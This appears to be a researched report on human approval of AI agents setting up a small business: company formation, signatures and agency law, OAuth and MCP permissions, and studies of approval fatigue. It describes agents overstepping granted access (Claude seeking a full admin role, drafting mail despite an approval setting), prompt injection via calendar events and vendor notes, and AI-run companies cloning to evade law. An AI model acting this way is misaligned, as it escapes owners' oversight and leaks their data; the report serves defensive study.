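Ramp has the person, rather than the agent, sign in through an emailed link, enter a Social Security number in Ramp's own form, and review and submit the application for a Ramp account. Ramp's command-line tool enforces part of this by rejecting any filing request that contains a Social Security number.

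The check on consent to the formation itself is weaker. Ramp instructs the agent to mention that incorporation costs money and to file only after the person is "OK with it". But the filing command has no field for that consent. It accepts a state, an industry code, names and sometimes a list of members. Once the person has submitted the account application, an agent that doesn't ask about the cost could apparently still file to form the company.

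The doola connector has a similar weak point. The agent is supposed to show a summary and wait for an explicit "submit", but it then makes the call that files the company itself. doola also doesn't check identities, and it tells the platforms that use its service that most of them don't need identity checks during formation.

Naive, which sells tools for AI workers, also files through doola but makes every founder pass an identity check first. According to Naive, the founder must then pay a $249 fee before the agent's call can release the founders' details and submit the filing. Doola therefore files with or without an identity check, depending on which product the owner uses.

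At Meow, the agent prepares the EIN application and the file for the bank's review. The founder answers four questions and verifies their identity.

Once Stripe approves an application, Atlas automatically puts the founders' signatures on the formation documents, which the terms make legally binding on them. A founder who expects to read the final papers before signing may therefore have no chance to object after submitting the application.

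Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reported that in 2025 Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, thought agentic AI probably couldn't start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. A year later, most of the human steps an owner encounters come from the formation service, the IRS or the bank. An owner who wants to rely on these steps for human sign-off should check which of them the chosen service enforces.

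### Approving a draft and signing it

Telling an agent "Looks good, go ahead" gives it permission to continue, but signing a government form also makes the signer answerable for what is on the form. The signer of an EIN application declares, under penalties of perjury, "I declare that I have examined this application". An owner who lets the agent sign without opening the form has declared something untrue, even if every entry is correct.

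An approval and a signature are easy to confuse on a screen because US law allows a signature to take many forms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic signature as any electronic symbol, sound or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. A click on "Approve" can therefore be a signature if the owner understands it as one, and a name typed by the agent may not be one if the owner never meant to sign anything.

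The agent can ask for approval of the plan at any time, but when it asks for a signature, it should show the finished document. A summary isn't enough, because the agent could describe the company as "an LLC owned by you" when the document lists two members.

For the shop, the approval request should include the state, all the possible names, each owner's share, the responsible party and the yearly cost. The owner knows these or can check them in a few minutes. The owner probably can't judge whether Delaware is better than Wyoming for tax, so a quick approval adds little on that point, and an accountant's answer would add more.

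### The UK checks the director first

The UK requires a human check before the filing. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) explains that since November 18, 2025, nobody can incorporate a company until its directors have verified their identities. People with significant control, such as those who own more than a quarter of the shares, have 14 days after incorporation to verify theirs. At least one director must be human.

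Directors verify their identities through the government's login service or an authorized firm. After a year, about 90% of live companies had complied, and the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the agency's first prosecutions in September.

An agent working for a UK founder has to wait for this identity check, whichever formation service it uses. But the check only confirms who the director is, not whether they want this particular company. A verified director receives a personal code to use in later filings. An agent that kept the code from the first company might be able to use it to form a second, so the owner should treat the code like a password.

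The UK also plans to require firms that file on behalf of companies to register as authorized providers. The law firm Knights reports that the government postponed this until at least November 2026.

### When software makes the commitment

An agent forming a company also makes contracts, for example with the formation service, the registered agent and perhaps a landlord. In the US, these contracts can bind the owner even if the owner never read them.

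UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without an individual's review. Two such programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

An agent's actions are usually easy to attribute to its owner when the owner started it and gave it the job. UETA's official commentary, written in 1999, treats a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. It also says that programs might one day act autonomously, and leaves room for courts to adapt.

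Under the law of agency, a person can bind the principal (the person they act for) if they have actual or apparent authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understood the principal to want, and apparent authority on what the principal led the other side to believe. Suppose a shop owner introduces an employee to a landlord as the person in charge of premises, but has privately forbidden leases above $1,000 a month. If the employee signs one for $2,000, the owner may still have to honor it, because the landlord had no way to know about the limit.

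The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments, so an AI agent can't be an agent under its definition. Courts could still apply agency law by analogy. An owner who gives an AI agent a company email address and the title "operations manager" gives suppliers reason to believe it can place orders. A private instruction to ask before ordering would be a poor defense against a supplier who never saw it.

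*Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) recounts a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay. The case concerned misleading information and doesn't bind US courts, but an owner who blames the agent should expect a court to reject that argument too.

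These rules don't let software certify facts in a government filing. A declaration under penalty of perjury concerns what the signer knows, whereas a contract can bind someone who never read it.

A company can't make contracts before it exists. If the agent signs a lease in the company's name on Monday and the formation takes effect on Thursday, the owner may be personally liable for the rent, which is the sort of risk the LLC was meant to remove. Before signing, the agent should wait for proof that the company has been formed, not just that the filing was submitted.

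An owner who discovers that the agent formed a company without permission should object promptly. If the owner uses the company to open an account or sell goods, that would probably count as ratification, which means accepting an unauthorized act after the fact.

### Bayern's company without people

All of this assumes that some person is using the tool. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that an LLC could end up with nobody in that position:

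1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves without passing the membership to anyone.
4. The company can still own property, make contracts and sue, and the program decides what it does.

The program never becomes a legal person, but it gets many of the practical benefits of being one.

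The weak point is the founder's departure, because LLC laws generally end a company that has no members, often after 90 days. Bayern treated this as a default that the operating agreement could change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that LLC law doesn't let software become independent this way. The 90 days seem meant to give heirs time to find a new member after a death, which favors Scherer's reading.

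Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible and dangerous. Courts can't imprison a program, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to prohibit these companies. Nay, founder of Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge (cited in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

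Even if Bayern is right about LLC law, the company would still have trouble with taxes and banking. The founder was probably the responsible party for tax, and the IRS would expect the company to name another individual within 60 days. A bank would also want a human. These obstacles matter less if the company holds only cryptocurrency and breaks tax rules.

A shop owner won't create such a company by accident, because the owner has to give up the membership first. But the argument is a good reason to require sign-off before an agent amends the operating agreement or transfers a membership.

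Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent could manage but that would still need an owner. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft, would require each "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC) to have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware business. One AIC couldn't own another. The first member would sign the formation certificate under penalty of perjury, or have an authorized agent sign it, and would need the technical ability to shut the AI down.

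In return, the member would be protected from the company's debts and, as long as the AIC had enough capital, generally wouldn't be liable for its actions. The exceptions include fraud, willful lawbreaking and business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. A member who never checked what the AI was doing could therefore still be liable.

The shop couldn't join the trial anyway. Participants could test their AI only with other entities, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals, so the shop couldn't sell to ordinary customers.

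Two researchers warn that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Cloning would be slow during Delaware's trial because every new test needs its own approved application and every AIC needs its own capital, but a permanent law might not keep those requirements. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would chair the oversight committee, co-wrote the op-ed promoting the plan with the founder of the company helping to develop it.

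TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee requested documents in October. According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature as of November 19.

### What an unwanted company costs

A company's duties continue even if it never sells anything. A Delaware LLC must keep a registered agent and pay a flat annual tax, which has long been $300. Many states also require an annual report, and NASS notes that Wyoming's covers the company's property and assets. Under the Atlas terms, the founders are responsible for taxes and filings, even after Stripe closes their account.

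Suppose the agent forms a Delaware LLC through Atlas for $500 (Stripe, *Incorporate your startup*), but the owner didn't want a company. The table uses assumed costs of about $200 for the cancellation fee, $200 for the late penalty on each overdue tax bill, and $300 for an accountant and the owner's time, and it leaves out interest.

| Cost | Cancelled in the first year | Discovered late in the third year |
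|---|---|---|
| Atlas fee already paid | $500 | $500 |
| Delaware annual tax | $300 | $900 |
| Late penalties | $0 | $400 |
| Registered agent after the first year | $0 | $200 |
| Cancellation fee | $200 | $200 |
| Accountant and owner's time | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $1,300 | $2,500 |

The first total is close to the $1,500 assumed earlier for the decision rule, and far above the loss at which asking becomes worthwhile. The case for asking gets stronger the longer the owner takes to notice, and an owner who didn't know about the company wouldn't be watching for its tax bills.

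Some mistakes cost much more. A foreign owner of a US LLC generally has to file Form 5472, which reports transactions between the owner and the company, and the penalty for missing it starts at $25,000. Under Delaware's standard formula, a corporation with 10 million authorized shares owes about $85,000 a year in franchise tax, but an alternative calculation often lowers a new startup's bill to $400. An agent that paid the first figure could overpay by tens of thousands of dollars, so the owner should approve the tax payment as well as the formation.

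Undoing the formation also takes a person's attention, because someone has to settle the company's debts, close its accounts, pay the final tax and file the cancellation. The IRS can close the tax account, but the employer identification number stays permanently assigned to that company. The doola connector can't dissolve a company yet, though doola lists dissolution as a future feature.

Delaying a company's start date can make a mistake easier to undo. Some states let the filer choose a later effective date, and Delaware lets the filer withdraw the document before that date. If the agent files on Monday with an effective date of the following Monday, the owner has a week to read the papers and stop the company from forming. The owner would still lose the filing fees, but wouldn't have a company to dissolve.

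## Should an agent open accounts and connect services on its own?

Besides a company and a web address, the shop needs email, a database, analytics and perhaps a newsletter. For each, the agent has to open an account or link one the owner already has. Most links are free, so a spending cap doesn't stop them. The intrusion at Vercel involved such a link.

### How an agent gets access to an account

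Most services let an outside program into an account through a standard called OAuth, which doesn't require giving the program the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines it as a way for a program to get limited access on a person's behalf, with that person's approval.

Suppose the agent wants a newsletter service to read the owner's Google contacts. Based on Google's guide for developers, the link works like this:

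1. The newsletter company registers its service with Google and receives an ID.
2. The service sends the owner's browser to Google with a list of scopes, the permissions it wants.
3. The owner signs in and sees a consent screen with those permissions. The owner can accept or refuse.
4. If the owner accepts at least one, Google gives the service an access token and a list of the scopes that the token covers.
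5. The service sends the token with each request. A token for Google Calendar doesn't open Google Contacts.
6. When the access token expires, the service can exchange a second key, called a refresh token, for a new one.
7. The owner can end the arrangement by removing the service in the account's settings.

The owner is needed only for steps 3 and 7. An agent that controls a browser where the owner is already signed in could click "Allow" itself, so the consent screen ensures human sign-off only if the agent can't access that browser.

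An agent with a browser may be able to use a service that hasn't been linked to it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval before every Gmail action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no such settings and used Gmail freely.

### Why access outlasts the task

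Access tokens typically last from several hours to a couple of weeks, according to *Access Token Lifetime*, a guide for developers. The service can then renew its access without involving the user, using an accompanying refresh token that often never expires. A connection that the owner approved for one mailing in March may therefore still work a year later.

OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire, as noted in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft for the IETF, the internet's main standards body. Each service decides. Google, for example, limits refresh tokens to seven days for most apps still in testing.

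Security researchers told IT Brief New Zealand that links between company accounts and AI software often remain long after setup, and that security teams mostly don't see them. Someone who steals the token for one of these links doesn't have to pass login checks, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

Withdrawing access can also be harder than it looks. Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, permission to use a folder. New sessions started without that permission, but an old session still had it after being reopened. The researchers found no way to revoke the permission permanently inside the app.

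When the job ends, the agent can list the links it created and remove the ones it no longer needs. Removing a link, like freezing a card, shouldn't need approval unless other people or services also depend on that link.

### Five kinds of access

"Connect the shop's services" could mean any of the five cases below. The last three describe how much a link permits. The defaults are suggestions.

| Case | What could go wrong | Reasonable default |
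|---|---|---|
| Opening an empty account | Unwanted terms, or a free trial that becomes a paid plan | Allow if the owner has already accepted the service and its terms |
| Linking an existing account | The agent or service reaches whatever the account already holds | Ask, and show the exact scopes |
| Read access | Private data leaks, and nobody can take it back | Allow for harmless data; ask for mail, files and customer records |
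| Write access | Messages, changes or deletions in the owner's name | Allow drafts; ask before granting power to send or delete |
| Administrator access | The agent can give itself or others more access | Ask every time, and look for a narrower role first |

An empty account has nothing in it to steal or damage. Cloudflare opens an account automatically for a new customer but sends an existing customer to a consent screen. This distinction is sensible because an existing account may already run the shop's live website. But if the agent opens a database account without asking and later copies the customer list into it, the copying needs a separate decision.

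An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can't change anything in it, but it could use the password-reset links and login codes that arrive there to get into accounts the owner never linked. Read-only access to just the shop's visitor counts carries no such risk.

Write access covers everything from saving a draft to emailing every customer. The Claude chatbot lets users set each Gmail action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for drafts, but Claude created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but the approval setting had failed. An owner who relies on such a setting should test it on something harmless first.

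Administrator access is the most serious case because it lets the agent create further access and often lets it switch off the controls on its own work. An agent can ask for it without bad intent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude tried to use a role that grants full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

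A person might have missed this, because an approval request that read "Grant billing access?" would have matched what the user wanted. The request has to name the actual role and what it permits, ideally next to the user's own words. Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude chose that role, but an agent trying to finish a job has an obvious reason to choose a broad one, since it is sure to include the permission the task needs.

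### Terms and statements in the owner's name

Opening an account usually means accepting terms and often means stating facts about the owner. Stripe already vouches for the owner's identity to Cloudflare, and Cloudflare invites any other platform with signed-in users to do the same. Such a platform can open a Cloudflare account for a user with a single request from its software. One login could therefore be used to open accounts at many companies.

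A sign-up form can include questions that vouching for identity doesn't answer. Suppose the newsletter service asks the shop to confirm that everyone on its mailing list agreed to receive marketing. The agent has the list, but it can't know how the owner collected the addresses. If it ticks the box to get past the form, it has confirmed other people's consent in the owner's name.

The owner can avoid many questions by giving the agent a short sheet of facts it can copy from without asking, such as the company's legal name, address and tax number. The agent should ask before stating anything that isn't on the sheet or accepting terms for a service that will hold customers' data.

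Email verification doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. A service may send a code to confirm that the owner is present, but an agent with access to the mailbox can read and enter it.

### What a tool's description leaves out

Once the shop has its accounts, the agent needs a way to use them. Many services offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the shared standard mentioned earlier, so an agent can use them without custom software for each provider. The provider runs a program called a server. The agent's software requests a list of tools from each server, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the server carries out the call.

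A server's list of tools can change after the owner connects it, so approving a server doesn't limit it to the tools it offered at the time. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that software show the inputs before sending them, which could reveal that the agent is about to pass on private data. These are only recommendations, and the protocol doesn't require any particular way of asking for approval.

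A tool's developer writes its description, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether it covers everything the tool does. A tool called "add customer note" might also email the customer, and a tool that runs database commands can read a table or delete it, depending on the command.

Developers can add labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) call these labels hints, because a server can falsely label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Software should treat unlabelled tools as destructive, but not all of it does. The maintainers also report that most software treats installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. Installing a server from an unfamiliar developer should therefore need its own approval.

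An owner would rather set rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", than rules about tool names. Yan, who also ran a user study of such rules, tested how well software can match tools to their possible consequences. Three people labelled 120 tools by what each could do, such as read, send, spend or delete, using only the tools' names, descriptions and inputs. Yan then compared their labels with those from four automatic methods.

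| Method | All labels match | Main label matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the description | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The scope method sorted each tool into read, write or administrator access and assigned all the actions that usually go with that level. It identified the main action about three quarters of the time but rarely got the full set right, because a level like "write" covers creating a file, sending a message and deleting a record. The 16.7% shows how little an owner learns from a screen that says only "read and write". It doesn't measure how informative Google's consent screen is, because real scopes can be more specific than these three levels.

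The language model did much better, though its exact matches fell to 69% on the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine its instructions. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. At that rate, if 30 of the shop's tools could delete something, a "never delete" rule would miss about four. The model also blocked 4% of the tools that it should have let through.

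Asking a person whenever the model was unsure cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was rarely unsure. Yet when Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, its action labels for five of them changed between runs.

Yan chose many of the 120 tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so ordinary tools may cause fewer errors. But none of the tool descriptions was deliberately misleading, and a hostile developer could write ones that make misses more common. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A "never delete" rule is safer if the access token also lacks permission to delete.

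### When two safe permissions combine

Like the actions described earlier, permissions that look harmless separately can cause harm when combined. The owner may have good reasons to let the agent read private files and to let it send messages, but with both permissions it can email the customer list to a stranger.

An honest mistake, such as attaching the wrong file, could cause this. An attacker would also need a way to put instructions in front of the agent. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through one tool and could run code through another, which was enough to send data out.

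The maintainers conclude that the risk belongs to the whole session, meaning everything the agent can use during a job, and not to any single tool. MCP makes risky combinations easy to assemble because users routinely connect tools from several providers. With a dozen connections there are 66 possible pairs, far too many for an owner to review. It is easier to ask three questions about each connection:

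| Connection | Private data? | Strangers' text? | Can send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list, read-only | Yes | No | No |
| Web browser, not signed in anywhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier inbox, read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Newsletter tool, send-only | No | No | Yes |
| Full mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The customer list and the browser together cover all three columns, as do the supplier inbox and the newsletter tool together. A full mailbox covers all three by itself, which makes it one of the riskiest things an owner can link.

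When a new connection would complete a risky combination of permissions, the approval request should mention what the agent can already do. "This agent can already read your supplier inbox. Allow it to send email too?" is much more informative than "Allow the newsletter tool to send email?" The owner can also have one agent read the inbox and another, without inbox access, send the newsletter. If one agent has to do both, it makes sense to require approval for each outgoing message once that agent has read text from strangers.

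### The employee or the administrator

In a company, the person who wants to link a service may not be the right person to approve it. Microsoft has moved many of these decisions from employees to administrators. Its notice, quoted in Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025), explained that employees who give outside apps access to files and sites can overexpose the company's content.

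In August 2025, Microsoft began blocking employees by default from approving four permissions that give apps access to files and sites. By late November, it had blocked 20 more, covering email and Teams chats and meetings, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Under the current default in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies*, employees can still approve many permissions for their own accounts, but they can't let most apps read their mail, calendar, chats or online meetings, or all the files they can open. They can ask an administrator for approval if their company has turned on that option. Popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird are exempt from the mail restriction.

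Microsoft's list of blocked permissions doesn't include Mail.Send, which lets an app send email as the user. The default therefore restricts access to private data more than outside communication. That removes one part of the dangerous combination, but an employee can apparently still let an agent email customers.

Google lets Workspace administrators mark each app as trusted, limited, restricted to specific Google data, or blocked, and review apps that employees have requested.

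An employee knows what the agent is trying to do. An administrator can better judge the app's developer and what the company would lose in a leak, but may not know why the employee needs the connection, and the launch has to wait for an answer. An administrator can also approve an app for everyone, after which Microsoft doesn't show employees a consent screen unless the app needs new permissions. The administrator should therefore consider the potential loss across all accounts, not just the one that prompted the request.

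Microsoft applies stricter settings only to future approvals, so an app that an employee linked last year keeps its access until someone revokes it.

A sole owner is both the employee and the administrator, so moving the decision to the administrator adds no second opinion. If the agent works through the owner's administrator login, it might be able to approve an app for the whole company. The owner should run the agent from an ordinary account and keep the administrator account for their own use.

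### Alternatives to repeated approval

The main ways to limit a connection without approving each use are narrow scopes, expiry dates and a separate account for the agent.

Narrow scopes are usually the best starting point, because the service rejects anything outside them. They can also simplify the agent's choices, since an MCP server may list only the tools that the agent's scopes permit. Google advises developers to request each scope when the app first needs it. For example, an app that saves events to a calendar should wait to request access until the user presses "Add to Calendar". This means more consent screens, but the owner can see what each one is for.

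An agent's permissions can expand after they are first granted. Microsoft lets a company create agents from a template and either list each permission they inherit or let them inherit all of the template's permissions. With the second setting, the agents automatically gain any permission that someone later adds to the template. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list of essential permissions.

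Expiry works well for links that the shop needs only briefly. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of stealing a token, and the theft would cost the shop $5,000. If the owner approves the link for a one-day job and forgets it, the average loss over a year is $50. If the link expires after seven days, the average loss is about $1, and the owner doesn't have to answer another question.

Weekly expiry isn't worthwhile for a link that the shop uses all year. The owner would have to renew it 51 times, which would cost $51 if each renewal took $1 worth of attention, and an attacker could still steal a working token at any time of year. As with cards, expiry also does little to stop fast misuse, because an agent or a thief can copy a mailbox within minutes.

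Short time limits can also interrupt the agent's work. Administrators can require users of Google's cloud services to sign in again after a set period of one to 24 hours, and Google warns that long-running jobs that rely on a person's login will fail when the session ends.

Few owners can currently choose an expiry date for the access they grant. Watson's IETF draft (2026) describes letting the user set a time limit when granting access, especially to sensitive data, but it was still a working draft when last updated in May 2026. Until services offer this, the agent can set a reminder to remove the connection.

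A separate account gives the agent its own identity, so the owner can see what it did and shut it off without changing anyone else's access. Google offers service accounts, which belong to an application instead of a person and need no user's consent when they work with the application's own data. Microsoft offers agent identities and says nobody can grant them certain high-risk permissions through its usual administration tools. This block is stronger than an approval requirement because an administrator can't approve one of those permissions by mistake.

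Giving agents separate identities can also skip a decision that someone should have made. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that new agents made from a template can receive a basic set of permissions without a consent screen. Whoever approves the template is in effect approving those permissions for every agent the company later makes from it.

A small shop can get much of the benefit with an extra mailbox. The owner creates an address for orders, has suppliers write to it, and gives the agent full access to that mailbox alone. The agent can answer suppliers without asking each time, but it can't see the owner's private messages or password-reset links. A planted instruction could still make the agent send a supplier's prices to a competitor, so the owner might let it write only to addresses on an approved list.

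## Do people catch a bad action when they are asked?

An enforced gate ensures that the owner is asked. How much harm it prevents depends on h, the chance that the owner refuses a wrong action when asked. Earlier examples mostly set h at one half, which may be far too high.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. Each tester worked with an agent in a test environment and answered its approval requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

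| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, the testers stopped 6, about 5%. Adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many approval requests. But each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been answering faster from the start.

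If 5% of actions are wrong and a question costs $1, the decision rule favors asking when the potential loss is above $118 at the early rate and $400 at the late one. So the agent should ask the owner about a $200 card at the start of the launch, but not after fifty other requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. The testers were working on projects that weren't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Both should have made refusals more likely. An owner's real rate could be well above or below 13.6%.

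Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the reviewer missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Requests and plans in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of those, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

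Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched approval requests off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions. But it suggests that many users read plans closely enough to disagree with them. Claude presents plans less often than it asks for permission, usually before the work starts, and a plan describes the job in terms the user knows.

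The shop's owner may likewise read a one-page launch plan more carefully than thirty separate requests. If the plan lists the shop's name, the company's owners, the card limit and the services, the shop's owner can correct them all at once. The agent then needs to ask again only before departing from the plan.

### What the reviewer can see

A person may also approve a bad action because the request leaves out what makes it bad. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

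The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the user has to know how the agent made the file and remember the original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways to present requests for sign-off. They assigned 20 of their 80 volunteers to each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious actions, for a total of 960.

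| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description, as in a conventional request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

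In the invoice case, the last design placed a statement just above the buttons. It began "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and went on to say that the agent would now send this file to the auditor. It didn't say whether this broke the user's rule, so the reviewer still had to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Stating the consequence didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either design.

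Reviewers with more information also refused more legitimate actions, 14% with the last design compared with 8% with the first. This rate corresponds to f in the decision rule, the chance of refusing a right action. For the shop, a mistaken refusal will often cause only a delay, because the agent can explain itself and ask again. The harm is greater if someone else registers the domain in the meantime.

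Even with the conventional request, the volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe actions, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks and people differed, and so did the frequency of unsafe actions. Someone who finds that half of all requests are malicious has good reason to keep reading them, but an owner whose agent is usually right can read carefully for a long time and find nothing wrong.

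A statement of the consequence also depends on software that tracks what the agent has done. In a separate test, the tracking software built by Hossain and colleagues flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the software misses a violation, the request may still look complete and falsely reassure the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers notice when the statement is wrong.

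### Errors that take work to check

Interrupting people makes them more likely to notice a problem, but the benefit depends on how easily they can check it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. The nine scenarios included travel, email and hiring. The study recorded whether people noticed anything unusual, which is not the same as refusing an approval request.

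People who saw only a notice at the start detected a problem in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious raised this to 25%. For a cover letter, which people could check by reading it, the alert raised detection from 6.3% to 40%. For an inflated travel price, detection rose only from 7.9% to 15%, because people had to go through the details of the options to find the error.

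The travel case is the most similar to buying something for the shop. A request like "Pay $400 for packaging?" interrupts the owner without showing whether $400 is too much. Including the last order's price or a second quote lets the owner judge the price much faster.

The request also has to be accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, the research browser described earlier. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that it had put all three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A request that listed the cart's actual contents would have shown the mistake.

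In a later study with another 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A clearer approval request can therefore reassure an owner without making them more likely to catch a wrong action.

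Supervision helps in some everyday tasks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites designed to manipulate shoppers and other users. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But participants were frustrated that the agent chose among several suitable options without consulting them, even though OpenAI's Operator asked before placing an order. At that point, the owner can refuse the purchase but may not know what the alternatives were.

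### What practitioners read, skim and refuse

Interviews help explain why people approve requests without reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

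About 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the 1,053-tester study suggests that people may pay considerably less attention than they think.

The shop's owner can't rely much on surprise to catch a bad request. An agent about to buy the wrong domain will ask for approval when the owner expects a question about a domain. The owner has to notice the difference between superseal.cc and superseal.club in a request that otherwise makes sense.

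About 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. But 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. These attitudes conflict for a mailbox, because read-only access exposes everything in it. Someone might approve a request described only as "read-only" but refuse it if it were described as "read all your email".

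Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A user may have clicked "allow" forty times because of a deadline, so the software shouldn't stop asking on the basis of those clicks.

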